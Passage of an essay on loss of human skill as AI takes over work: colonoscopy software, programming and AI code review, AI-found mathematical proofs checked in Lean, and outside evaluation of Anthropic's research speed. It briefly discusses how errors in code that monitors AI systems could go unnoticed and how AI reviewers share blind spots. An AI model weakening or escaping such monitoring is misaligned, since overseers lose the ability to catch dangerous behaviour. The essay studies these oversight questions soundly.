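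Henry and East also noticed that, in the Japanese data, doctors working without AI had found significantly more cancers and more high-grade adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers give the figures for high-grade adenomas as 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. But the two groups had equal numbers of patients, and doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. The percentages appear to be shares of all the polyps found, so the AI figure looks low partly because doctors using the software found so many small ones.

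Doctors found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, a difference that is harder to dismiss. The reply points out that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so a doctor would hardly need software to see them, and concludes that the patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed. That seems right, but it also weakens the reassuring result. If the patients examined without AI had more disease, detection among them may have stayed steady because there was more to find.

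### Weighing the three studies

The studies may conflict less than they seem to. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this could reconcile the results, since a habit of waiting for the AI to draw a box around a polyp would show up in Poland but could fade in Norway. The Polish rate also counts adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest, so doctors who had stopped noticing those would do worse only in the Polish study.

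Together, the studies suggest that using the software for a few months is unlikely to cause a large, lasting loss of skill. They don't rule out a temporary drop in attention when the software is off, or establish whether AI contributed to the fall in detection in Poland.

These studies have little bearing on the effects of years of constant use. In Poland and Japan, the doctors did roughly half their colonoscopies without AI, so they were getting the regular unaided practice that people worried about deskilling recommend. The Norwegian doctors used the software for only one phase. A doctor who had the software on every day for a decade would be a closer match to the accountants' seven years.

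### A trial that could settle it

Budzyń and colleagues ask for randomised crossover trials, in which half the doctors would start with AI and half without, and then swap. This would avoid the fixed order of the Norwegian trial. But if AI causes a lasting loss of skill, the doctors who started with it would still be affected during their months without it, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

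A cleaner design would randomly assign clinics to use the software every day or not at all for at least a year, then switch it off everywhere for two months. Lower detection in the AI group during the first week would show that using the software had affected the doctors. If detection recovered within a few weeks, they had probably been paying less attention, and if it stayed low, they had probably lost skill. If all doctors were equally good, each group would need about 800 colonoscopies in the period being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. Because doctors vary in skill, the trial would need considerably more. It should include trainees and record inspection times and the size and type of each polyp.

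Researchers could also show every doctor the same recorded colonoscopies, with known polyps and no boxes, before and after the year. This would remove differences between patients, and no patient would have to go without the software for the test. But it would not measure how well a doctor moves the camera.

The American veterans' health system randomly chose which facilities received the software, and 816 doctors worked across the two groups. It could have tested for deskilling on a large scale by turning the software off for a few weeks at the 42 facilities that had it. The system has since decided to buy the software for all its facilities, so it will soon have no comparison group.

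### What colonoscopy can show about checking

In colonoscopy, finding polyps and checking the software take nearly the same skill, because a doctor can catch a polyp the software missed only by searching the lining as if the software were not there. A doctor who finds fewer polyps alone would therefore probably also catch fewer of the software's misses. None of the three studies counted the polyps that the software failed to mark and the doctor found anyway, which would measure this directly.

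The best place to look for a loss of skill would be sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer. The software did not improve their detection in the American study, so patients depend on the doctor to find them. The Polish study did not count them in its detection rate. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov objected to this in a letter, and the Polish researchers agreed that the loss might be greater for these lesions.

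Even a proven loss of skill among these doctors would not amount to a loss across society. The study covers 19 people at four clinics and has no data on whether anyone else can catch the software's mistakes. Colonoscopy is also unusually closely monitored. Its researchers have an agreed measure of performance, Norway keeps a national registry of results, and other specialists publicly criticized the Polish study in detail within weeks. If an update made the software worse, a registry could reveal the fall in detection.

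But once the software is always on, a registry that records only one detection rate per doctor would measure the doctor and the software together. A doctor's unaided detection rate could fall a long way without changing the recorded rate.

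## Software: who understands code that AI writes?

Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all the code in the autopilot, the accountants' tax program and the software that marks polyps, and they checked each other's work through code review. A programmer submits a proposed change, which many companies call a pull request and Meta calls a diff. Automated tests run on it, and a colleague reads the new lines, asks questions, and approves the change or sends it back. The programmer then merges an approved change into the codebase, the full body of code behind a product. If the change causes trouble later, the team can revert it, which means removing it.

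Programmers who lose skill may miss errors that can harm people far from the company that wrote the code, because hospitals, banks and tax offices run on software. They may also miss errors in AI systems, which are software too, and in the software that companies use to train, test and monitor those systems. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes about 80% of the code that goes into the company's codebase, according to Clinton in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. If Anthropic's engineers could no longer find faults in Claude's code, those faults could end up in the tools they use to check Claude.

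### Learning a library with an assistant

An experiment from Anthropic tested whether AI help stops programmers from learning to check code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio. Trio is a library, or package of ready-made code, that helps a program do several things at once, such as fetching one record while it waits for another.

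Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. They could all read short instructions and search the web. Half, picked at random, also had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write complete answers.

Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged about four points less out of 27, a gap Shen and Tamkin describe as 17%, or two grade points. They had not finished the exercises significantly faster either. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked why code fails. This fits the pattern in the exercises, where the median participant without AI ran into three errors and the median AI user one. People without AI had to work out each fix themselves, which is probably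 how they learned to find bugs. Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance, so it deserves less weight than the overall result.

They also watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had used the assistant. Three patterns of use were associated with good quiz scores and three with poor ones.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
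|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to find and fix their bugs | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

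The people who handed their debugging to the AI spent the longest on the exercises and learned the least, so spending time on a task evidently wasn't enough to learn from it. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked only about concepts may have been stronger programmers to begin with. A company can't infer from these scores that telling trainees to ask for explanations would solve the problem.

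The session took about an hour, and participants took the quiz right after the exercises. Nobody tested them again a month later, when those who worked without AI might have forgotten what they learned or the others might have caught up. Participants also had less reason to learn Trio than someone whose job depended on it. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so the trial suggests that even experienced people can fail to learn a new skill when AI does the work, but it did not test whether their old skills fade.

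In the first of two early pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite a stricter warning. An employer that asks programmers to practise without AI, as some airlines ask pilots to fly by hand, may find the rule hard to enforce.

### From assistants to agents

Programmers increasingly use agents that edit files directly, instead of chat assistants whose code they have to put into the program themselves. They seem to get more done with agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a field study at Microsoft in which developers who adopted agents merged more changes, and the increase lasted.

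Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested a closely related question in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026). They had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Some students had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves.

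The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features to their game without the agent. The agent group did hardly better, even though they started from better programs.

In both groups, students who knew more about web programming understood their code better. But in the agent group, they didn't produce better first versions than students who knew less. A manager looking only at the finished games could not have told which students understood their code. The managers at AccComp had the same difficulty with their accountants.

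Half the questions asked students to remember code they could no longer see, which reviewers don't need to do. The agent group did not do clearly worse on the questions about how the page would behave if someone changed part of the code. Those questions are arguably the closest to real reviewing, so the study is weaker evidence that agent users would miss errors in their code than that they know it less well.

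### What Anthropic's staff said in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Participants estimated that they used Claude in about 60% of their work, yet more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. They gave Claude tasks with results they could easily check, and usually kept high-level design for themselves. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was clever but dangerous in a way only an experienced person would recognise.

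Some feared losing the deeper skills they needed to write and criticise code. Some also had fewer chances to mentor colleagues, because junior staff took their questions to Claude. The study relied on opinions and self-reports and did not test anyone's skill. It is now most useful as a baseline for seeing how far practice has changed. By October 2026, one Anthropic team was letting some changes through without human approval.

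### How the Claude Code team checks its code

The team that makes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has Claude write about 90% of its code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), a post written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, explains how the team checks that code.

Before anyone submits a change, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the code without having seen the first one's work. After submission, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate review looks for security problems. A classifier then estimates the risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, though changes to some parts of the code always require a person's approval. Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly switch off a feature that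 causes problems.

The aim is for most changes to involve at most one human, who can be the author. Even the author may do little of the follow-up. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), an agent now commonly handles the work after submission, such as fixing a problem that a reviewer found.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to the Claude Code team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of how all the parts of the codebase work together. The results so far do not suggest that this is ruining the product. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

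This is serious evidence against the view that quality collapses once people stop reading most of the code. But it comes from a company that sells the tool, and it compares two periods in which much else may have changed. Agents may have submitted many more small, harmless changes, which would lower the reverted share without making the difficult changes safer. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. A revert also requires someone to notice a problem. The team tracks incidents as well, but neither measure shows whether its engineers could still find a bug without Claude.

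### More code than people can read

Meta is under pressure to automate code review because reviewers are struggling to keep up with the amount of new code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a year, changes per developer rose by 51% and the number of significant lines in each change merged by a person rose by 105.9%. This suggests that each developer is producing roughly three times as much code. AI agents account for more than 80% of the growth. Reviewers handle a falling share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups have thousands of changes waiting.

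When reviewers fall behind, they can still approve everything by reading less carefully. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, March 2026) relayed customers' reports that reviewers were skimming many pull requests rather than reading them closely. So companies are often choosing between machine review and hurried human review.

Meta has built a system called RADAR that can approve a code change with no human reviewer. A statistical model first estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and riskier changes go to people. A language model then reads the code. To accept it, the model must report confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find only safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code or adding tests. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often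 as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

These ratios are large, but most of the difference could come from selection. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then have less than a tenth of the flagged group's incident rate, whoever reviewed them. Meta has probably become good at choosing which changes don't need human review. To find out whether RADAR reviews code better than people do, Meta would have to assign similar changes at random to RADAR or to human reviewers.

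Adams and colleagues also point out that human review spreads knowledge among engineers. They think the trade-off is favourable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they warn this may change as automation expands. An engineer who no longer reviews simple changes may also know less about the surrounding code when reviewing difficult ones.

### Fewer juniors to train

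Code review can also help train junior engineers by teaching them how experienced developers think (Houck, 2026, *What are code reviews even for?*). A junior engineer submits a change, a senior one explains what is wrong with it, and the junior fixes it. An AI agent can now take the junior's place in that exchange, and companies may see less reason to hire juniors.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the newest figures on young workers, from American payroll records that run to June 2026. (Brynjolfsson also worked on the study of support agents.) It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups has fallen by about 11%, while the number in the other three has grown by about 10%. The exposed groups therefore have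 about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (about 89 for every 100 in 2022, rather than 110).

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people, rather than losing or dismissing many more of them.

These figures cover all exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson told Thompson in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that software developers were one of the groups with a very striking decline. According to a newsletter by Sivan, the 2025 version of the study found a 20% fall among developers aged 22 to 25 between October 2022 and July 2025.

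Besides AI, possible causes include the steep rise in interest rates in 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to expand, and heavy hiring by many technology firms during the pandemic. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, while other critics blamed over-hiring, remote work or distortions left by the pandemic.

There is fairly good evidence that interest rates are not the main explanation. The gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026, well after rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers control for how strongly rate rises affect each occupation. The researchers' February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), argues that rates influence overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately.

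Over-hiring is harder to rule out for programmers. The gap persists when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry can't explain what happened to young people in other exposed jobs. But because that test excludes programmers, it can't show why companies hired fewer of them. The researchers also point out that young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others by November 2022, so the later fall is more than a correction. But this finding covers the exposed occupations as a group, and programmers may have been further above their old level than the rest.

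Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their figures do not establish the cause of the pattern. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll records than in national surveys. AI is still probably part of the explanation, because the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use it to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to support their own work. How much of the fall among programmers is due to AI is unknown.

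Hiring fewer junior engineers now will probably mean fewer senior engineers later, whatever the cause, but the cause affects how long the shortage is likely to last. Lower interest rates would end a hiring slump caused by high rates, but better models will probably worsen one caused mainly by AI.

### The case for letting machines do the reading

Someone who trusts AI review could reply that nobody understood large codebases before AI either. Engineers left, their documentation went out of date, and those who stayed each knew a few parts of the system. Reviewers were often tired, rushed or distracted by trivia. Houck cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code they wanted reviewed. An AI reviewer can read every line of every change at any hour. If tests, several AI reviewers, gradual releases and a quick way to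 undo mistakes together let fewer errors through than people did, requiring a human to read the code could make software worse.

Osmani (2026) argues much of this case in *The Code Nobody Reads*, but acknowledges having a stake in it from helping to build such a tool. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them before release. Many of these bugs had presumably got past a human reviewer. The company's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect.

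These are good reasons to add an AI reviewer, but weaker reasons to remove the human one. A list of past incidents contains only bugs that human reviewers missed, so it leaves out any that people caught and the AI would have let through. The 1% figure counts false alarms, so it doesn't show how many real bugs the AI overlooks. The AI reviewer would also have missed two-thirds of the bugs behind the incidents.

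AI reviewers may also miss the same problems. In the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the software developer paddo (2026) objects that every reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. The developer's logs contain 51 reviews in which another company's model examined a change after Claude had reviewed it. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug. These bugs included a refund that the program counted twice and a flaw that let one user read another's files.

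The logs are rough evidence. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large change produced 12 of the 29 reviews. Some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review, and Claude judged which findings were real. But the point about shared blind spots is plausible. paddo also found that Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while a Google model passed them each time. Adding more copies of Claude to the vote would probably not have helped, but adding a different model might have.

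A second model is cheaper than a second engineer, which favours machine checking. But if thousands of companies use the same model to write and review their code, they may all let through the same kind of error.

### Old ignorance and new

An AI agent can write code that no person has ever understood. Most large products have never had anyone who understood the whole codebase, but when people wrote the code, nearly every part had at least one person who had worked out how it should behave. Their knowledge was scattered and some of it was lost when they left, but together they covered most of the system.

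Engineers can ask Claude to explain such a part. In the 2025 survey, 42% of Anthropic's respondents used Claude every day to understand code. Asking Claude is often faster than finding the colleague who wrote the code, and it may teach engineers a lot. But if Claude misunderstood what the code was supposed to do, its explanation may contain the same mistake.

Reading each other's code also kept teams in agreement about how a system worked. The 2013 Microsoft study that Osmani cites classified 570 review comments and found that only 14% concerned defects. In the rest, reviewers shared context, taught, suggested better approaches or maintained the team's habits. So machines that are good at finding bugs can replace only a small part of what reviewers used to do. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that having to read someone's code and ask them questions was slow,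 but that some of that slow work was how people came to share an understanding.

How much this loss matters depends on the code. Osmani argues that teams can stop reading code line by line sooner when they can easily check it in other ways and easily undo a failure. A broken button on a website meets both conditions, since users complain within minutes and the team can restore the old version. For such software, the evidence from Anthropic and Meta supports relying mostly on machine review.

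Errors are much harder to notice in code that monitors an AI system. If an error stops a monitor from detecting dangerous behaviour, the monitor will raise no alarms, just as it would if nothing were wrong. The team could go for years without a reason to investigate, as AccComp's accountants did. A machine can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but someone still has to know whether the specification is right. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Anthropic says that it still wants human experts to review security-sensitive code, though it expects that the need for people will change as models improve.

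Anthropic is well placed to check whether those experts are keeping their skill. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case for its AI reviewer and drops any change to the reviewer that doesn't raise its score. Once a year, the team could give some of the same cases to its engineers to review without Claude, and record how many bugs they find.

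## Mathematics: can a machine check replace human understanding?

Automated tests and AI reviewers can both miss a bug, but the program Lean checks mathematical proofs so strictly that nobody has to trust whoever wrote them. The fourth step of the argument is that no substitute can make up for lost human skill, but if one can, it is probably Lean. Mathematicians tried it on a large scale in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems were solving famous open problems faster than people could read the solutions.

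### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first defines an even number as twice some whole number. They then write the two numbers as 2m and 2n and use a rule of arithmetic to turn 2m + 2n into 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number. Each step must follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem, and a shared library called Mathlib supplies many of those theorems.

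A small program called the kernel verifies every inference and rejects the proof if one fails. An AI can search for the proof by any method, because the kernel checks only the result. Users still have to trust the kernel and check that nobody has added an unproved assumption, but that is far easier than checking hundreds of pages of argument.

Lean is also stricter than a human referee. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in the Computational Complexity blog post *Complexity and Lean* (2026). A short proof he posted in 2025 assumed that a computer could carry out a few simple operations quickly. He thought this too obvious to mention, but it is very complicated to prove in Lean.

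But the kernel checks only the theorem as written. If a careless author defines an even number as four times a whole number, Lean will accept almost the same proof. The proof will be valid, but it will be about multiples of four. Only a reader who knows what "even" should mean can catch the mistake. In advanced mathematics, where definitions build on other definitions, that reader may have to be a specialist.

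A valid proof may also leave its readers with no idea why the result is true. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 checking every step of a handwritten proof. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, which he didn't have. He really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

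### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle made of a list of conditions, each with up to three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about a billion for 30 variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that even the best method needs 2 to the power cn steps, for some fixed number c greater than zero. Other researchers then showed that if this was true, many other problems had no fast solution either.

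On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had found an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) explains that the exponent in the algorithm's running time is at most a constant times n × (log log n)/√(log n). The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn, however small c is. OpenAI also published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards.

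People still had to check whether the formal statement in the Lean proof matched what OpenAI meant. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien confirmed within a day that it did. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. OpenAI's paper does not mention this threshold. No computer could store a puzzle that large, so the algorithm will not speed up any real calculation.

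People also had to work out what followed from the refutation. Fortnow points out that results that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. The algorithm also does not help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity rather than the best possible bound. Fortnow, who had not verified OpenAI's proof himself, advised readers to start with O'Donnell's. By late November, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026), a blog post by a writer with a physics doctorate, had outlined the argument for general readers, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) had reported a still simpler refutation. OpenAI also arranged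 for Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis 27 years earlier, and a third theorist to verify and study its proof.

### Rewriting Claude's proof

Also in October 2026, two researchers published a reworked version of another AI discovery, about two standard problems. One, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The other, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about n³ steps. Experts widely believed that nobody could lower either exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a draft from two years earlier that gives one reason for this belief. Many people had tried and failed, though the draft acknowledges that this is not mathematical evidence.

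Claude discovered an algorithm that refutes both of the experts' beliefs, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) report in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The published exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would by itself save only about 1% of the steps, and the method has enormous overheads, so for now its importance is theoretical.

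The result depended heavily on earlier human work. Researchers had already found ways to convert 3SUM and APSP into a problem about finding triangles in a network. They did this to argue that the triangle problem must be hard, since a fast solution to it would also solve the other two quickly. Claude found a fast solution to a version of the triangle problem, and the earlier conversions turned it into faster algorithms for dozens of other problems. The solution adapts a 1982 method for multiplying grids of numbers, skipping calculations that affect only unneeded entries.

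Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed, so they were well prepared to understand why this one worked. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm, extended it to more problems and tried to explain it to non-specialists. They also worked out which problems now have faster solutions and for which ones the result only removes the evidence that they are hard. They left out slightly faster algorithms, found with Claude's help, because these were much more complicated. Claude then verified the main results in Lean. Lean could confirm that either version was correct, but choosing the one people could follow took human judgement.

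These two cases show that in late 2026 some people could still understand a surprising AI result within days or weeks. But both results were among the year's most important in the field, so they attracted some of its best specialists, who had trained without AI. Specialists like these may not study less famous results.

### More proofs than readers

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the manuscripts would take a while to process. Some had Lean proofs, but for the rest mathematicians first had to check whether the arguments were right.

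The Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report, the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with Claude for about six weeks to prove this 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Members of the Lean community compiled it independently and confirmed that it passes, but in late November people did not yet understand how it works. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

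Mathematicians can still rely on the theorem. The conjecture is short and many of them understand it, so they can check the statement without following the proof. This is a counterexample to the claim that nothing can replace human checking. Even if every number theorist forgot how to check a long argument, Lean would still reject an invalid one.

They can't yet explain why the hypothesis is true or reuse the ideas elsewhere. Human proofs sometimes have this problem too. Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding several famous ones and trusted the authors and other readers. But at least the authors understood those proofs.

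### Will anyone still learn to understand them?

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint declaration on this problem, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to signal new insight, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until, ideally, students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that if companies mass-produce solutions without mathematicians willing to develop them, this "human transmission chain" will break. They also say that supervisors often choose a problem because it will develop a student's skills. If AI solves such problems first, students' training could suffer even if every answer is correct.

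Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disputes that this would be new. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, already more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may likewise take a whole community of mathematicians to interpret an AI's work. That seems plausible, and the weeks after the Exponential Time refutation looked much like it. But such a community needs new members, and the declaration contains no figures on whether it is losing them.

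*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, conducted between 17 September and 8 October. Of those who answered the question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay over the previous couple of months.

This figure is worrying, but it is easy to read too much into it. Respondents reported whether the probability had gone up or down, so someone who went from 95% to 90% sure of staying counts the same as someone about to quit. The survey spread through email lists, group chats and word of mouth, mostly in the United States, and worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. The researchers say it is not rigorous data collection. Almost all the answers came in before OpenAI's October release, which could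 have changed many people's views.

More importantly, an intention to leave doesn't show a loss of skill. Most of these people have not left, and some who do will be replaced by others who like the new kind of work. The written answers are more relevant to skill, but they are only anecdotes. One respondent sometimes asks AI to break down a difficult argument, and says that each time makes it harder to work through the next one alone. Another compares an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks whose planks are all solid, but says that someone who has never climbed through the valley doesn't know why the bridge had to be there. A third lost several weeks on a project because a relevant paper was entirely AI-generated and none of its human authors could explain it clearly.

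Other respondents say they learn faster because AI can answer a question about a paper immediately, so they don't have to wait for their next meeting with an adviser. It is unknown whether this makes up for struggling less with hard problems. One respondent's first paper came from a tedious calculation that an older student needed done. AI could do that calculation now, but if it had done so then, the respondent would have missed the practice and a mentor who helped throughout the doctorate.

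Universities could give young researchers a stronger reason to understand their own papers. Computational Complexity's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) quotes hiring guidelines from a group of theoretical computer scientists. The group wants departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test how thoroughly the candidate understands them, for example in a blackboard talk. This is a little like a pilot's simulator check, but it is only a proposal and would test people when they apply for a job, not every year.

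Who writes the simplified proofs would be a better sign of lasting skill than any survey. If researchers who trained after 2026 are still writing them in ten years, the skill has been passed on, but it probably hasn't if the only people writing them were already experts in 2026.

### Work without a theorem

Lean works as a substitute because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove. Most of the work that AI does in law, medicine and policy can't be specified that exactly. A program can check that a supply contract names a delivery date and that its clause numbers match. But the client also wants the contract to protect the company when something goes wrong, which no lawyer can write as a theorem. Whether a treatment suits a particular patient depends on facts about that patient's body that no proof can supply, and people disagree about what a good housing policy should achieve.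 To prove that an AI system is safe, regulators would first have to agree on a precise definition of safety.

Some office work does have exact rules. At AccComp, the accounting firm that dropped its fixed-asset software, a program could have checked every month that someone had recorded the difference between the two sets of depreciation figures. But somebody would have had to ask for that check, and by then the accountants didn't know anyone had to record the difference.

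## Outside checks on AI companies: who has the knowledge and the access

Anyone can download Lean and use it to check a published proof, but people outside an AI company can't check how fast its unreleased models are improving unless the company shares its records. In November 2026 a nonprofit published such an assessment of Anthropic, after the company had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

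The third step of the four-step argument is that understanding concentrates in a few organisations as more individuals lose skills. Understanding of the most capable AI systems does seem to be concentrated, but mostly because of secrecy, computing costs and pay, which would have this effect even if no accountant or programmer had lost any skill.

### Where the researchers went

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of new AI PhDs going to work in industry rose from about a fifth in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020. They also found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford's AI Index, which counts notable models rather than the largest ones, put industry's share at nearly 90% in 2024.

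Most of this shift came before ChatGPT, so workplace use of AI assistants can't have caused it. Companies could pay researchers more than universities could, and they had the computers to train large models. A researcher who moves from a university to an AI company keeps her skills, but she may no longer be free to publish what she learns.

Universities then have fewer people to teach the next generation, and students who can't afford to train a large model don't gain the tacit knowledge that comes from doing it. This resembles never-skilling, but the students lack practice because they don't have enough computing power, so cheaper computing would help them more than a rule against using AI.

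The companies also recruit from the bodies that might check them. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, objects that the chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, had taken a senior role at Anthropic and intended to keep both jobs. Someone with two such jobs may understand AI very well, but Onwurah is worried about independence, which training can't provide.

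### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. It set out to assess how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If each model helps build the next, regulators may have much less time to respond than they expect.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI's automation of research is plausibly the reason.

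METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and took no payment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which included training metrics, the computing power used in each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

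Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR's central estimate was that progress on the index had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies across the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

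A reader with only the index could therefore believe that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR's confidence in a figure near two depends partly on evidence that the reader can't see.

### Expertise, access and consent

METR needed inside access to do this work. The scores of unreleased models made it much harder to believe that there had been a single jump, with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue exactly that. METR also needed the company's records to rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

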